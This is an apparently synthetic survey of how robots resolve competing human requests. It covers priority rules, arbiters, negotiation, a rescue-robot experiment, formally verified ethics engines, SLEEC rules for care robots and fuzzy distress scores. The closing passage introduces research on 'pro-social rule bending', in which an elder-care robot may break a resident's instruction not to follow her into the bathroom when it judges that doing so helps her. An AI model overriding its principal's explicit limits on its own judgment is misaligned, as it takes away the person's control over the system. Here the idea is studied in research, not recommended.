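# Fixed priority rules, central arbiters and negotiation: how autonomous systems decide between competing human requests

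## The problem of competing requests and the usual answers

A robot or software assistant that serves several people will sometimes be unable to meet all their requests, so someone must wait or go without. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues give the example of a nurse robot on a hospital ward in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026), a position paper on when a machine should refuse an order. One patient asks the robot for a glass of water while another patient nearby shows signs of cardiac arrest, and the second patient's own robot is too far away to help. The nurse robot leaves the water and goes to the patient in distress. Slavkovik and colleagues add that the thirsty patient should not be able to overrule it, because obeying would seriously harm someone else.

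Few people would dispute that a hospital robot should respond to an emergency before fetching water for another patient, but maximizing efficiency can favor the opposite order. Suppose the hospital measures its robots by the average time until a patient's request is done, and the water takes 2 minutes and the emergency 30. If the robot fetches the water first, it finishes the two jobs at 2 and 32 minutes, an average of 17. If it goes to the emergency first, it finishes at 30 and 32 minutes, an average of 31. The robot therefore scores better by fetching the water first. A designer can fix the measure by giving more weight to the emergency patient's minutes, but this requires a judgment about whose loss is worse, which throughput data can't provide.

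The choice is ethical as well as technical because one person's gain is another's loss, and somebody has to decide which loss is acceptable. In *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026) grant that existing scheduling methods keep service robots safe and efficient, but object that these methods do not address which user ought to come first. In one of their examples, several robots taking people through an airport all need the lift, and one passenger would like an elderly person to have it first. Another passenger might think that a missed flight matters more. Most conflicts between users are probably closer in seriousness to this one than to a cardiac arrest.

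### Rules, arbiters and negotiation

Designers have mostly handled competing requests in one of two ways. The first is a *fixed priority rule*, a ranking of requests, people or principles that designers set before the system runs and the system applies unchanged. Slavkovik and colleagues sketch one for a single machine: it must operate safely, then it should further the goals people set, then it should be efficient.

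In many such rankings, a higher-ranked consideration always wins, even when much more is at stake for a lower-ranked one. This is called *lexical priority*, after the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. The political philosopher John Rawls, whom Whitfield quotes in *The Priority of Liberty*, thought an advantage of this was that nobody ever has to balance one principle against another.

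*Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) defines priority orders formally. A rule is a function $r$ that assigns each possible course of events a non-negative number for how badly it violates the rule. A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order. Course $x$ is at least as good as course $y$ if, for every rule $r$ that $x$ violates more than $y$ does ($r(x) > r(y)$), there is a higher-priority rule $r'$ that $x$ violates less ($r'(x) < r'(y)$).

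Suppose the nurse robot ranks "leave nobody in mortal danger" above "do what patients ask". Going to the emergency scores 0 on the danger rule and 1 on the request rule, while fetching the water scores 1 and 0. The robot goes to the emergency because that option does better on the higher-ranked rule. It would do the same if the danger score for fetching the water fell from 1 to 0.001, because the patient in the emergency was almost certainly fine, and a hundred patients were waiting for water. The order is lexical in the full sense when every rule ranks above or below every other. The definition also allows two rules with no ranking between them, in which case the order can't settle a conflict between those two. The system then needs a *fallback rule*, which decides when the main procedure gives no answer. A common one is first come, first served.

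Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from a 1942 short story, are the familiar example of a lexical order. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law. It must protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the other two. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025), a paper on planning with ranked objectives, compares its own objectives to these laws and explains that the tiniest improvement in the first objective outweighs a large improvement in the second. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the example of a robot with "don't kill" at the top of its list. The robot may refuse to drive to fetch a coffee, presumably because every drive carries some chance of a fatal accident.

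The laws in Asimov's 1942 story act as weights rather than as a strict ranking. A robot on Mercury has an order to fetch selenium from a pool that turns out to be dangerous to it. Its makers had strengthened the third law, self-preservation, because the robot was expensive, and the order was a casual one, so the two pulls cancel at a certain distance and the robot runs in circles around the pool. Under a strict ranking, obedience would have beaten self-preservation and the robot would have gone in. A second limit matters more for a ward full of patients. The laws rank kinds of duty, so they don't settle which of two people comes first when both claims fall under the same law.

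The other usual answer is a *central arbiter*, a single component, server or human office that receives all the competing requests and decides among them. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) has people arbitrate the conflicts that software cannot resolve, either during development or once the system is in use.

Since about 2023, some researchers have proposed a third answer, *negotiation*, in which software exchanges offers and replies on its users' behalf until it reaches an agreement or fails to. Negotiating software is much older, but Autili, Memon and colleagues (2026) note in *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* that most work on it concerns prices and the allocation of resources. In the newer proposals, the software negotiates over what its users think is right.

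### Hard ethics and soft ethics

The law narrows the choice before any of these procedures starts. Roboticists describe this with two terms from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, though they use them in a slightly different sense.

In *Soft Ethics and the Governance of the Digital*, Floridi (2018) defines hard ethics as the moral reasoning that makes or shapes the law. His examples are the dismantling of apartheid in South Africa and the Icelandic legislation that makes employers prove they pay men and women equally. Soft ethics, which he also calls "post-compliance ethics", covers the same moral ground but concerns what one ought to do beyond existing regulation, without trying to change it or get round it.

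In the robotics papers hard ethics has become the law itself. Autili and colleagues use the term for the constraints that law, regulation and safety requirements impose, and picture these as an envelope around everything the system may do. Soft ethics is the room for choice inside. They illustrate it with a drone that monitors the environment. Aviation safety and airspace rules bind the drone absolutely, while people may legitimately differ over how much data quality to give up for the privacy of nearby residents or the peace of the wildlife. *Operationalizing Human Values* draws the line in much the same place, with safety and certification on the hard side and autonomy, privacy and fairness on the soft. (Fairness is an awkward entry on the soft list, since discrimination law already fixes part of it in many countries.)

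A second change is from organisations to individuals. Floridi mainly has in mind companies, governments and other organisations that must decide how to behave in situations that regulation doesn't cover. *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (2024) quotes his definition and then applies it to individuals, whose moral preferences the software is to collect and represent. Reichert and colleagues go further and equate soft ethics with the ethical preferences of a robot's users.

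In work on competing requests, hard ethics means what law, regulation and safety rules require of a system. Soft ethics means the choices those rules leave open, where the system should follow users' own moral preferences. Deciding which of two thirsty patients gets the first glass is a matter of soft ethics. The cardiac arrest would normally fall under hard ethics, and in Reichert and colleagues' design such an emergency overrides users' preferences.

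Floridi's hard ethics can condemn a law, and that ability is lost when his distinction is borrowed for robots. He thinks soft ethics suits places where regulation is already on the right side morally, and that it would be a mistake to rely on it where governments or companies disregard human rights. A robot that takes the law as its outer limit depends on the same condition. If the law treats some group unjustly, so will the robot, and its users' preferences can only adjust its behaviour within that limit.

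### When the priority is settled, and who applies it

Choosing among fixed rules, central arbiters and negotiation involves two questions, though the literature often treats the three as rival answers to one. The first is whether priority is settled at *design time*, while people are building the system, or at *run time*, while it is operating. The second is whether a single arbiter applies that priority or several parties do, each acting for itself.

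Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995) describe most of the possibilities in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*. They imagine mobile robots that share a building but were programmed by different people. Two robots on a collision course could appeal to a central traffic controller, or negotiate and each move slightly to the right. Alternatively, the designers could prevent head-on collisions by agreeing beforehand that every robot keeps to the right of the path. Three of the table's examples come from their paper, and the one at the top left comes from Slavkovik and colleagues' ranking.

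| | One arbiter applies the priority | Several parties apply the priority |
|---|---|---|
| **Settled at design time** | A nurse robot checks every request for safety, then human goals, then efficiency | Every robot in the building keeps to the right |
| **Settled at run time** | A traffic controller tells two robots which way to move as they approach each other | The two robots negotiate, and each moves slightly to the right |

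Fixed priority rules occupy the top row and central arbiters the left-hand column, so a system can be both, as the nurse robot is. An argument against deciding at design time therefore doesn't apply to the traffic controller, and an argument against central control doesn't apply to the keep-right convention. Negotiation, in the bottom right, differs from the nurse robot in both respects. When a negotiating system does better or worse than a fixed central one, it takes care to work out which difference was responsible.

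A priority rule fixed at design time sets the criterion for choosing between requests, but the winner may not be known until the conflict arises. For example, one of Shoham and Tennenholtz's traffic laws makes robots take turns at certain junctions in order of arrival, and in a tie, the robot moving along a column of the grid goes first. The nurse robot also needs current information, including the location of the other patient's robot.

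Fixed rules look better in the traffic examples partly because little is at stake. It doesn't matter which side of the path the robots use as long as they all use the same one, and a robot that loses a tie at a junction is delayed only briefly. But ranking patients imposes a real loss on a particular person, so an arbitrary tie-break that would be sensible in a warehouse needs a justification on a hospital ward.

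### The case for the usual answers

People can know beforehand what a system with a fixed rule will do. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 48 designs for ethical machines, counts predictability as a property of those that work from principles people set in advance. Engineers can also check such a system against its rule. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) describes a small demonstration with a human and a robot among safe and dangerous objects. A simulator predicted the outcome of each task the robot might do, and a supervising program used Asimov's laws to rank the tasks from better to worse. When an ethical code ranks options this way, engineers can verify whether the system picks the least bad one. Passing this check shows that the program follows its code, but the code may still be a poor one, and *Specifying Agent Ethics*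 treats Asimov's laws as a test case with obvious shortcomings.

Fixed rules are also quick, because a system can look up which of two requests ranks higher without exchanging messages. Shoham and Tennenholtz warn that without any laws, robots might have to negotiate at every step.

Shoham and Tennenholtz's simplest traffic law prevents collisions but can force robots to take long detours. The robots move on a square grid with $n$ rows and $n$ columns and cannot sense one another. The law makes them all follow a single winding loop that passes through every point. They can then never collide, and each reaches any goal in a number of steps of order $n^2$, which Shoham and Tennenholtz state as a theorem. But on a 10 by 10 grid, a robot that wants the point just behind it must travel 99 steps round the loop. Rules for ethical choices also have drawbacks. Tolmeijer and colleagues point out that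 every exception makes a rule longer, that an order of importance can be hard to determine, and that the designer must think of all the relevant rules before anyone uses the system.

The main argument for a central arbiter is that it has information individual robots lack. A ward server that receives every request can tell when a robot is idle two doors away or a worse emergency has begun down the corridor, while a robot with information only about its own patient cannot. The server can also apply one standard, so that two patients in the same condition get the same answer regardless of which robot is nearby or who else is asking. Nothing would ensure this consistency if each pair of robots settled its own conflicts.

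However, Shoham and Tennenholtz foresee an arbiter "deluged by pleas". They also doubt that a controller with full information is realistic in general. They cite a Stanford plan for a building with about a hundred mobile robots, which members of the department would program individually. A hospital that owns all its robots could centralise more easily.

Reichert and colleagues say that current approaches rely on static rules or centralised arbitration and leave out the ethical preferences of the people the robots serve. Autili and colleagues make a similar criticism of priorities set at design time. The two criticisms are hardly independent, since Memon and Autili co-wrote both papers and both papers recommend negotiation. Still, the criticism has some force, because neither the nurse robot's ranking nor the traffic controller involves asking anyone on the ward what they would think fair.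 A hospital could ask its patients for their preferences before writing the ranking, or give those preferences to the central server. The criticism is strongest where preferences differ so much between people or occasions that no ranking written in advance could reflect them.

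## A rescue robot with one rule and two people in danger

A fixed rule that puts human safety first gives a robot a clear task as long as only one person needs help. In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) tested what happens when two people need help at once, using small wheeled robots called e-pucks. The rescue robot's errand was to cross a 220 by 180 cm arena to a goal position. A square of floor 60 cm wide counted as a hole. The hole existed only in software, and the rescue robot was given its position. Two other e-pucks, H and H2, stood in for humans. They could steer around obstacles but had no information about the hole and drove straight towards it.

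### How the robot chose its actions

The rescue robot relied on a *consequence engine*, a simulator that predicts what each possible action would lead to, both for the robot and for anyone near it. Every half second, the engine took the current positions and headings of all the robots from a tracking system. It then simulated ten seconds for each of about 30 places the rescue robot could move to next, on the assumption that H would keep going straight at its current speed. (The simulator ran about 600 times faster than real time, so it could cover these 300 simulated seconds in half a second.) The engine scored the outcomes, and the robot started on the best action. Each round used new measurements and kept nothing from the previous one.

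Winfield and colleagues illustrate the scoring with a simplified case in which a robot and a human are both heading towards a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 means a low-speed collision, and 10 means a fall.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | The robot collides with the human |
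| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it takes the action that is least dangerous for the human. Here the human's danger scores differ, and the lowest is 4, so the robot goes ahead right and accepts a collision, although two other actions carry no risk to it.

On the moving e-pucks, the engine scored each candidate position with a sum instead of this table. Positions closer to the goal scored better. When the simulation predicted a fall, a second, stronger term improved the scores of positions near the robot in danger.

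### One person in danger, then two

The rescue robot first ran its errand alone. A straight path from its start to its goal would have crossed the hole, but it went around the hole every time. In the next trial, H also drove towards the hole. The rescue robot left its route and cut in front of H. H's obstacle avoidance turned it away, and the rescue robot then continued to its goal. This worked in every run. The method depends on H swerving when something gets in its way, which a real person might not do.

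For the third trial, Winfield and colleagues added H2 and started both stand-ins at the same distance from the hole. They ran it 33 times. By Winfield's own account, the rescue robot saved one of the two in 16 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. The paper gives matching percentages, with at least one saved in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

The 19 successes depended a lot on chance. The robots never started at exactly the same place or moment, so the engine sometimes predicted danger for one stand-in half a second before the other, and the rescue robot was already heading toward the first before the engine predicted danger for the second. If the first rescue was quick, the robot occasionally had time for the second.

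In the 14 failures, the robot also had time to save one of the two stand-ins. Winfield studied the videos and found that the robot sometimes "dithers": it set off towards one stand-in, turned towards the other almost immediately, and lost the time it needed to reach either.

Two features of the design together cause the dithering. The rule puts people above the robot's errand but doesn't rank one person above another, so when H and H2 are in equal danger, a tiny difference in the predictions determines the choice. The engine also recomputes everything each half second with no record of its last choice, so a tiny difference in the other direction reverses it. Recomputing less often would be a poor fix, because H doesn't drive in a perfectly straight line, and Winfield and colleagues credit the constant recomputing with correcting the simulator's errors as the rescue robot gets closer.

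### Committing to one person

The obvious repair is to make the robot stick with the person it has started to help unless the other person's danger is greater by some margin. If $d_{\text{current}}$ is the danger to the person the robot is heading for, $d_{\text{other}}$ the danger to the other and $m$ the margin, the robot switches only when

$$d_{\text{other}} > d_{\text{current}} + m.$$

The invented scores below show how much danger each stand-in would be in without help. They rise as both stand-ins approach the hole. The small differences between the two stand-ins' scores represent measurement noise.

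| Time | Danger to H | Danger to H2 | Robot heads for, with no margin | Robot heads for, with a margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 7.0 | 6.9 | H | H |
| 0.5 s | 7.2 | 7.4 | H2 | H |
| 1.0 s | 7.7 | 7.5 | H | H |
| 1.5 s | 7.9 | 8.2 | H2 | H |

Without a margin, the robot changes direction three times in a second and a half and may reach nobody. With a margin of 1, it keeps heading for H. It can still respond to a real change. If H2 sped up and its score jumped to 9.5 while H's was 7.9, the gap of 1.6 would exceed the margin and the robot would turn towards H2.

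The margin has to be larger than the noise, which engineers can measure. But the margin also determines how much worse off the second person must be before the robot abandons the first, and engineers can't settle that by measuring.

The repair also includes no criterion for who should be saved. In the example, the robot commits to H because of a difference of 0.1 in the first reading, and if the noise had gone the other way, it would have committed to H2 just as firmly. One could defend a random choice between two people with equal claims, since it treats neither as less important. A reader who commented on Winfield's account pointed out that in Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn*, a robot facing an exact tie chooses at random and then sticks to its choice. But sensor noise is a poor way to make a random choice because it can be biased. If the sensors regularly picked up children later than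 adults, the robot would save adults more often, even though nobody had decided that it should.

Winfield and colleagues could have programmed a rule for choosing between H and H2, but chose not to because they thought such a rule should rest on ethics rather than engineering. Winfield adds that they wanted to see how the robot would handle a balanced dilemma. This is reasonable in a laboratory where nobody can get hurt, but leaving the rule out of a working robot would be a choice that harms people. Even with a rule as simple as "always save H", the robot should have rescued at least one stand-in in nearly all of the 33 runs, since it never failed when it had only one to save.

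Later robots from the same research programme had safeguards against needless switching. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, applied the idea to NAOs, which are small humanoid robots. Their software enforced the best option only if its score beat the next best by at least 0.2. All four of their experiments used a single stand-in for a human, so they never tested this margin on a choice between two people. Taken literally, the rule might have failed in that case, because two equally good rescues would score within 0.2 of each other and the software would enforce neither. A robot designed to stick with one rescue therefore also needs a way to choose it in the first place.

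*On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (Bremner, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes a repeat of those experiments with a redesigned robot, again with one stand-in. The robot treats two possible tasks as equally safe for the human if both keep the human far enough from danger (1.5 m in most of the experiments), so small changes in sensor readings matter less. But when both tasks leave the human inside that distance, even a tiny difference counts. If a designer extended this comparison to two people who were both close to a hole, the dithering could return.

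A video from Vanderelst's experiments also shows a two-person dilemma. Winfield captions it "our indecisive robot can save them both" in *Could we make a moral machine*, but one clip can't show how often the robot saves both people.

### What engineers can prove about the robot

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the consequence engine for *model checking*, in which software checks every possible run of a program for violations of a stated property. They could do this because the rescue robot's rule was explicit.

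Their engine filters actions in a strict order, first by the harm to humans and then by the harm to robots. At each stage it keeps only the actions with the lowest total:

$$\text{keep}(A) = \{a \in A : S(a) \le S(a') \text{ for every } a' \in A\}$$

$A$ is the set of actions not yet ruled out, and $S(a)$ is the total harm that action $a$ does to everyone of the kind in question. Of the actions that pass both filters, the robot takes the one that brings it closest to its goal.

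Suppose a fall counts as 10 and the robot can save H or H2 but not both. Each rescue has a total of 10 and doing nothing has a total of 20, so both rescues pass the first filter. If the rescues are equally safe for the robot, both also pass the second, and the robot saves whichever person is more convenient for its errand. The choice in a tie no longer depends on noise, but it depends on the robot's errand rather than on anything about the two people.

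Dennis and colleagues tested the engine in a simulated grid of 5 by 5 squares with a hole in the centre. At each step, two humans each had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The model checker confirmed that the robot always reached its goal, and that whenever it registered a human in danger and had a safe path to them, that human never fell in. It could not confirm that nobody ever fell, because sometimes the hole lay between the robot and the second human. The researchers also calculated that the chance of a fall was zero for the first human and about 72% for the second.

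The proof is weaker than it sounds for a case with two people in danger. When both humans moved towards the hole together, the robot's opening move to the far corner had always put the hole between it and the second human. The robot therefore never had to choose between two people it could reach, which Dennis and colleagues acknowledge was an artefact of the set-up. It could also get to any square in a single step, so it lost no time by changing direction. The dithering that left both stand-ins unsaved in 14 runs therefore could not have appeared in this model.

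Dennis and colleagues got a more general result by checking the engine without the grid. They gave it four abstract actions with every combination of predicted outcomes, and proved that it would select an action that would put a human in the hole only if all the other actions would do so too. Tests with physical robots could not prove this, however many were run, because the next run could always be an exception.

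However, the proof covered a different program from the one that drove the e-pucks. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) explains that the verification replaced the numerical scores with logical comparisons of how severe an outcome was and whether a human or a robot suffered it. Bremner and colleagues later concluded that it is hard to extract an accurate model from decision code embedded in a larger program. They put their robot's ethical rules in a separate module, which software translates automatically for the model checker.

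With two tasks to compare, the checker took less than a minute to verify each of three properties based on Asimov's laws. With three tasks, it still hadn't finished after a week, when Bremner and colleagues stopped it. It did finish once they assumed that the comparisons were consistent (if one task beats a second and the second beats a third, the first beats the third), but each property still took between 64 and 77 hours. A hospital robot with dozens of requests to compare would need a faster method.

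Engineers could use the same techniques to verify a ranking of individuals. Dennis and colleagues' engine ranks kinds of actor, but a kind can have a single member, so a designer could rank H above H2 and then prove that the robot follows that order. The engine cannot work out the order itself, and Dennis and colleagues say that somebody must decide the priorities beforehand.

Approval from the people affected is not enough either. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* describes a smart home that was supposed to evacuate its occupants in a fire at night. Its rule, a version of the doctrine of double effect, forbade using anything bad as a means to something good. The designers had given the lights a value of −1 because they use electricity, and people's safety a value of +10. People needed the lights to see their way out, which made the lights a bad means to a good end, so the rule forbade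 the evacuation. The designers missed this themselves, and they doubt that most people asked to approve the rule would have noticed.

They recommend checking specific scenarios as well as the rule, such as whether the house always evacuates people in a fire. For the rescue robot, a comparable check would be whether at least one person survives whenever the robot has time to reach either of the two. The 2014 design would fail this check, since neither person survived in 14 of its 33 runs.

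## A care robot whose rules carry exceptions

The rescue robot's rule only put people before its errand, so it gave no guidance when two people needed help. Designers of care robots write longer rules that include exceptions. These are called *SLEEC rules*, after their social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) defines a SLEEC rule as having one default response, which further clauses, called *defeaters*, can replace with another response under stated conditions.

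Beverley Townsend and other researchers introduced the format in 2022. Their standard example is a healthcare robot that a patient asks to open the curtains. The robot opens them, unless the patient is undressed, in which case it leaves them closed and tells her why. A second defeater applies if she is highly distressed, and then the robot opens them after all. The second defeater overrides the first, with these results:

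| Is she undressed? | Is she highly distressed? | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes or no | Opens the curtains |
| Yes | No | Leaves them closed and explains |
| Yes | Yes | Opens the curtains |

The robot's choices in this table depend on defeaters, which let privacy outrank the request in one circumstance and not in another. A lexical ranking of privacy and obedience could not produce the same choices. If privacy ranked first, the robot would keep the curtains closed for every undressed patient, however distressed, and if obedience ranked first, it would open them for everyone who asked. The rule is still fixed and predictable, because the people who write it decide on the defeaters before the robot starts work.

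### A patient who refuses her medicine

*Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction* (Townsend, Parnell and colleagues, 2025) applies the format to a harder case, a hypothetical robot that gives a patient her medicine. A timer goes off, the robot tells her that her medicine is due, and she refuses it. Respect for her autonomy is a reason to leave her alone, while preventing harm is a reason to give it to her anyway. Neither principle should always take priority. Missing a vitamin tablet does little damage, but a diabetic who goes without insulin may become seriously ill. Townsend and colleagues point out that avoiding harm shouldn't automatically come first, because the harm may be trivial and the infringement of autonomy grave.

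Here, one patient's wishes conflict with her health. Rules with exceptions could also handle conflicts between two patients, for example with a rule to help whoever called first unless the other is in danger.

Townsend and colleagues work out the rules on a *decision ladder*, a diagram based on Jens Rasmussen's research on human performance. The left side goes up from an alert (the timer), through the available information, to a diagnosis of the situation. At the top, the decision-maker predicts the consequences of each option and compares them with the goals. The right side goes down from the target state, through tasks and procedures, to the action. An ordinary ladder has one way down, but Townsend and colleagues first draw two, for critical and non-critical medicine, and then four, after adding how urgent the medicine is and how many times the patient has refused it.

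| Medicine | Further condition | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, such as insulin | High urgency | Gives it and calls support immediately |
| Critical, such as an antibiotic | Moderate or low urgency | Waits two hours, then gives it and calls support |
| Non-critical, such as a vitamin tablet | Fewer than 10 refusals in a row | Doesn't give it, and counts the refusal |
| Non-critical | 10 refusals in a row | Calls support and resets the count |

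Whether the medicine is critical determines which principle wins, and for critical medicine the urgency determines how soon the robot acts.

The ladder also divides the work between the robot and people. The robot can notice the alert and diagnose the situation, but Townsend and colleagues think people such as doctors, carers and patients are needed to weigh the goals at the top. These people would decide behind what Rawls called a veil of ignorance, as if they didn't know whether they would be the patient. Townsend and colleagues didn't consult any of these groups for this example and leave the interviews to future work, so the priorities in the table are their own.

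They then write the rules in a notation that a robot can process. In plain words, the finished rule for critical medicine is:

```
when    the patient refuses and the medicine is critical
then    give it and call support within 1 minute
unless  the urgency is below medium
then    give it and call support within 2 hours
```

This doesn't quite match the table. The second row covers moderate and low urgency, but "below medium" covers only low, so the robot would give a medicine of medium urgency within a minute of the refusal. "Within 2 hours" also sets a deadline rather than a delay, so the robot could give even a low-urgency medicine at once. A lawyer would probably want another defeater, because in many countries an adult who understands the consequences may refuse even life-saving treatment. That makes her refusal a matter of hard ethics.

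Two of the paper's five authors helped design the notation, so inexperience with it doesn't explain the slips. But a reader can find the slips by reading four lines. Finding the same mistakes in a robot that had learned its behaviour from examples would be much harder.

### Finding rules that contradict each other

A robot may need dozens of rules, and the lawyer who writes the consent rules may not know what the doctor has written about emergencies. Engineers have built software to check such rule sets before anyone uses the robot. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) explains that one approach compares rules two at a time, while a tool called LEGOS-SLEEC checks the whole set at once.

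*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) describes how LEGOS-SLEEC works. A *trace* is one possible history of the robot, recording which events happened, when, and which conditions held at the time. A rule set $R$ permits the traces that break none of its rules, and $L(R)$ is the set of those traces. LEGOS-SLEEC checks for four kinds of problem by determining, for each, whether a certain trace exists.

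| Problem | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rule $r$ conflicts with the others | No trace in $L(R)$ triggers $r$ | One rule requires the robot to open the curtains within 30 minutes of a request, and another forbids it to open them for 40 |
| Rule $r$ is redundant | No trace that the other rules permit breaks $r$ | Two other rules already make the robot open the curtains within 20 minutes, so a 30-minute limit adds nothing |
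| The rules are too restrictive | No trace in $L(R)$ includes a desired behaviour | The robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave within 15 minutes of the call, but it ought to stay for 30 |
| The rules are insufficient | Some trace in $L(R)$ includes an undesired behaviour | The robot has no duty to open the curtains for an undressed patient, but may open them anyway |

The word "unless" in the last example is easy to misread. A defeater that names no alternative response cancels the robot's duty to open the curtains but does not forbid the robot to open them.

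LEGOS-SLEEC turns the rules and the test into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, which either finds a trace that fits or proves that none exists. The proof shows which rules are responsible.

Some rules conflict only in particular situations. To find these conflicts, the software looks for a history in which the robot has broken no rule so far but must break one whatever it does next. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a smoke alarm that goes off while a person who hasn't agreed to a call to the emergency services is lying on the floor. One rule requires the call within 300 seconds, and another prevents it. In *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems*, the tool found a conflict that arises when a patient changes her consent while a system is tracking her vital signs outdoors.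 The new consent rules out the tracking, but stopping would defeat the goal of monitoring her, and the controller gets stuck.

Feng and colleagues tried the tool on nine case studies, including care robots and drones that detect tree disease. Eight people, among them an ethicist, a lawyer and a psychologist, wrote 233 rules, and the tool found 62 problems. Kolyakov and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the first paper, report 40 problems for the same number of rules and don't explain the difference. The two counts work out to one problem for every four to six rules, even though the people writing them were trying to write good ones.

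Users of the first version found its output hard to read because it listed the value of every condition at every moment. Kolyakov and colleagues cut the list to the conditions that appear in the conflicting rules, which shortened it from 21 conditions to 3 for a driver-monitoring system. Four practitioners compared the two versions, and all resolved problems faster with the new one. But each used the two versions on different case studies, and the new version also had auto-completion, so it isn't clear how much the shorter output helped. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) describes another remedy, which uses a language model to explain the conflicts to people without technical training.

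Once the rules are consistent, a program can apply them mechanically. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) shows how to translate them into classical logic, so that the program can derive the robot's obligations from what the robot observes. But LEGOS-SLEEC would find no conflict in the medicine rule above, because treating a medium-urgency medicine as an emergency creates no contradiction. It would detect the mistake only if someone had listed the result as undesired behaviour.

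### More situations than anyone can review

The surest way to find a missing defeater would be to check every situation the robot might meet. Suppose ten yes-or-no conditions matter for each patient, such as whether she is dressed, distressed or able to consent. They can combine in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways. At a minute each, an author would need about 17 hours to check them all, which is tedious but possible. Two patients, each with her own ten conditions, give $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ combinations, which would take two years of work day and night. If the rules must treat the two patients alike, swapping them makes no difference, but that still leaves 524,800 combinations.

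Ten conditions is a low estimate. According to Kolyakov and colleagues, the case studies in their collection have 25 on average. If all 25 were yes-or-no conditions, they would allow more than 33 million situations for a single person.

A general rule is useful because it covers every situation that meets its conditions. "Keep the curtains closed while the patient is undressed" depends on only one of the ten conditions, so it covers 512 of the 1,024 possible situations. Its author assumes that the other nine conditions make no difference in any of those 512, but the example of the distressed patient shows that they can. An exception for distress splits the 512 into two groups of 256, and the author then makes the same assumption about the remaining eight conditions in each group.

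Someone writing a rule for the robot cannot consider the conditions one at a time and add up the results. Townsend and colleagues cite the philosopher Shelly Kagan, who argued that the moral importance of one factor can depend on which others are present. For example, a patient's refusal to take medicine counts for much less if she is confused about what the medicine is.

Software can search all these situations for contradictions, which are a matter of logic, but a person has to judge whether the robot does the right thing in each one, and nobody will have done that for most of the million situations. Townsend and colleagues concede that their method can't guarantee that the people writing the rules have found every defeater, only that they can add more when needed. On a hospital ward, the need may become clear only after the robot has treated someone badly. Some researchers conclude that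 robots should learn their users' preferences at run time.

### When a patient counts as highly distressed

The curtain rule depends on whether a patient is "highly distressed", and a robot needs a precise test for that. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) proposes one based on *fuzzy logic*, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1.

"Undressed" works in a similar way. The patient scores each type of garment by how dressed it makes her and sets a threshold for the total. With a threshold of 0.8, she counts as dressed in a shirt (0.4) and a skirt (0.5), but not in one sock (0.12) and a hat (0.11).

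For distress, the robot uses the patient's age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature. Each reading belongs to some degree to categories such as "medium" and "high". Each combination $i$ of categories has a distress level $D_i$, which is 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium or 0.8 for high. It also has a weight $w_i$, which is the lowest of the four degrees to which the readings fit. The distress score is the weighted average:

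$$D^* = \frac{\sum_i w_i D_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

In Assadi and Inverardi's example, the patient scores 0.635. Their threshold is 0.6, so the robot opens the curtains although she is undressed.

They chose 0.6 because they take any higher score to be mostly high distress. By their formula, that need not be so. If only medium and high distress apply, a score of 0.635 puts 55% of the weight on medium:

$$0.55 \times 0.5 + 0.45 \times 0.8 = 0.635$$

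High distress would carry at least half the weight only if the threshold were 0.65, and the robot would then leave the curtains closed.

The heart-rate categories are doubtful too. For a 40-year-old, a heart rate counts as fully high only above 180 beats per minute, which is roughly the maximum at that age during hard exercise. A patient in bed can be very distressed at a much lower rate.

Assadi and Inverardi worked through this one rule on paper and report no trial with a robot or with patients, so there is no evidence yet that the score tracks distress. Fuzzy logic lets the robot combine several readings, but the designers still have to choose a cut-off for distress. They choose it for every patient, whereas each patient makes her own decision about clothing.

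### A robot that may break a rule for someone's good

In *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, Ramanayake and Nallur try to handle exceptions that nobody wrote into the rules. Their robot may break a rule when doing so would benefit someone, which they call *pro-social rule bending*. They take this term from research on people who do the same.

In the simulation, an elderly resident lives alone with a robot that follows her around and records her daily activities, so that others can spot cognitive problems. She tells it not to follow her into the bathroom, where she spends 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If she stays much longer, the robot can't see through the wall to tell whether she has fallen or just wants to be left alone.

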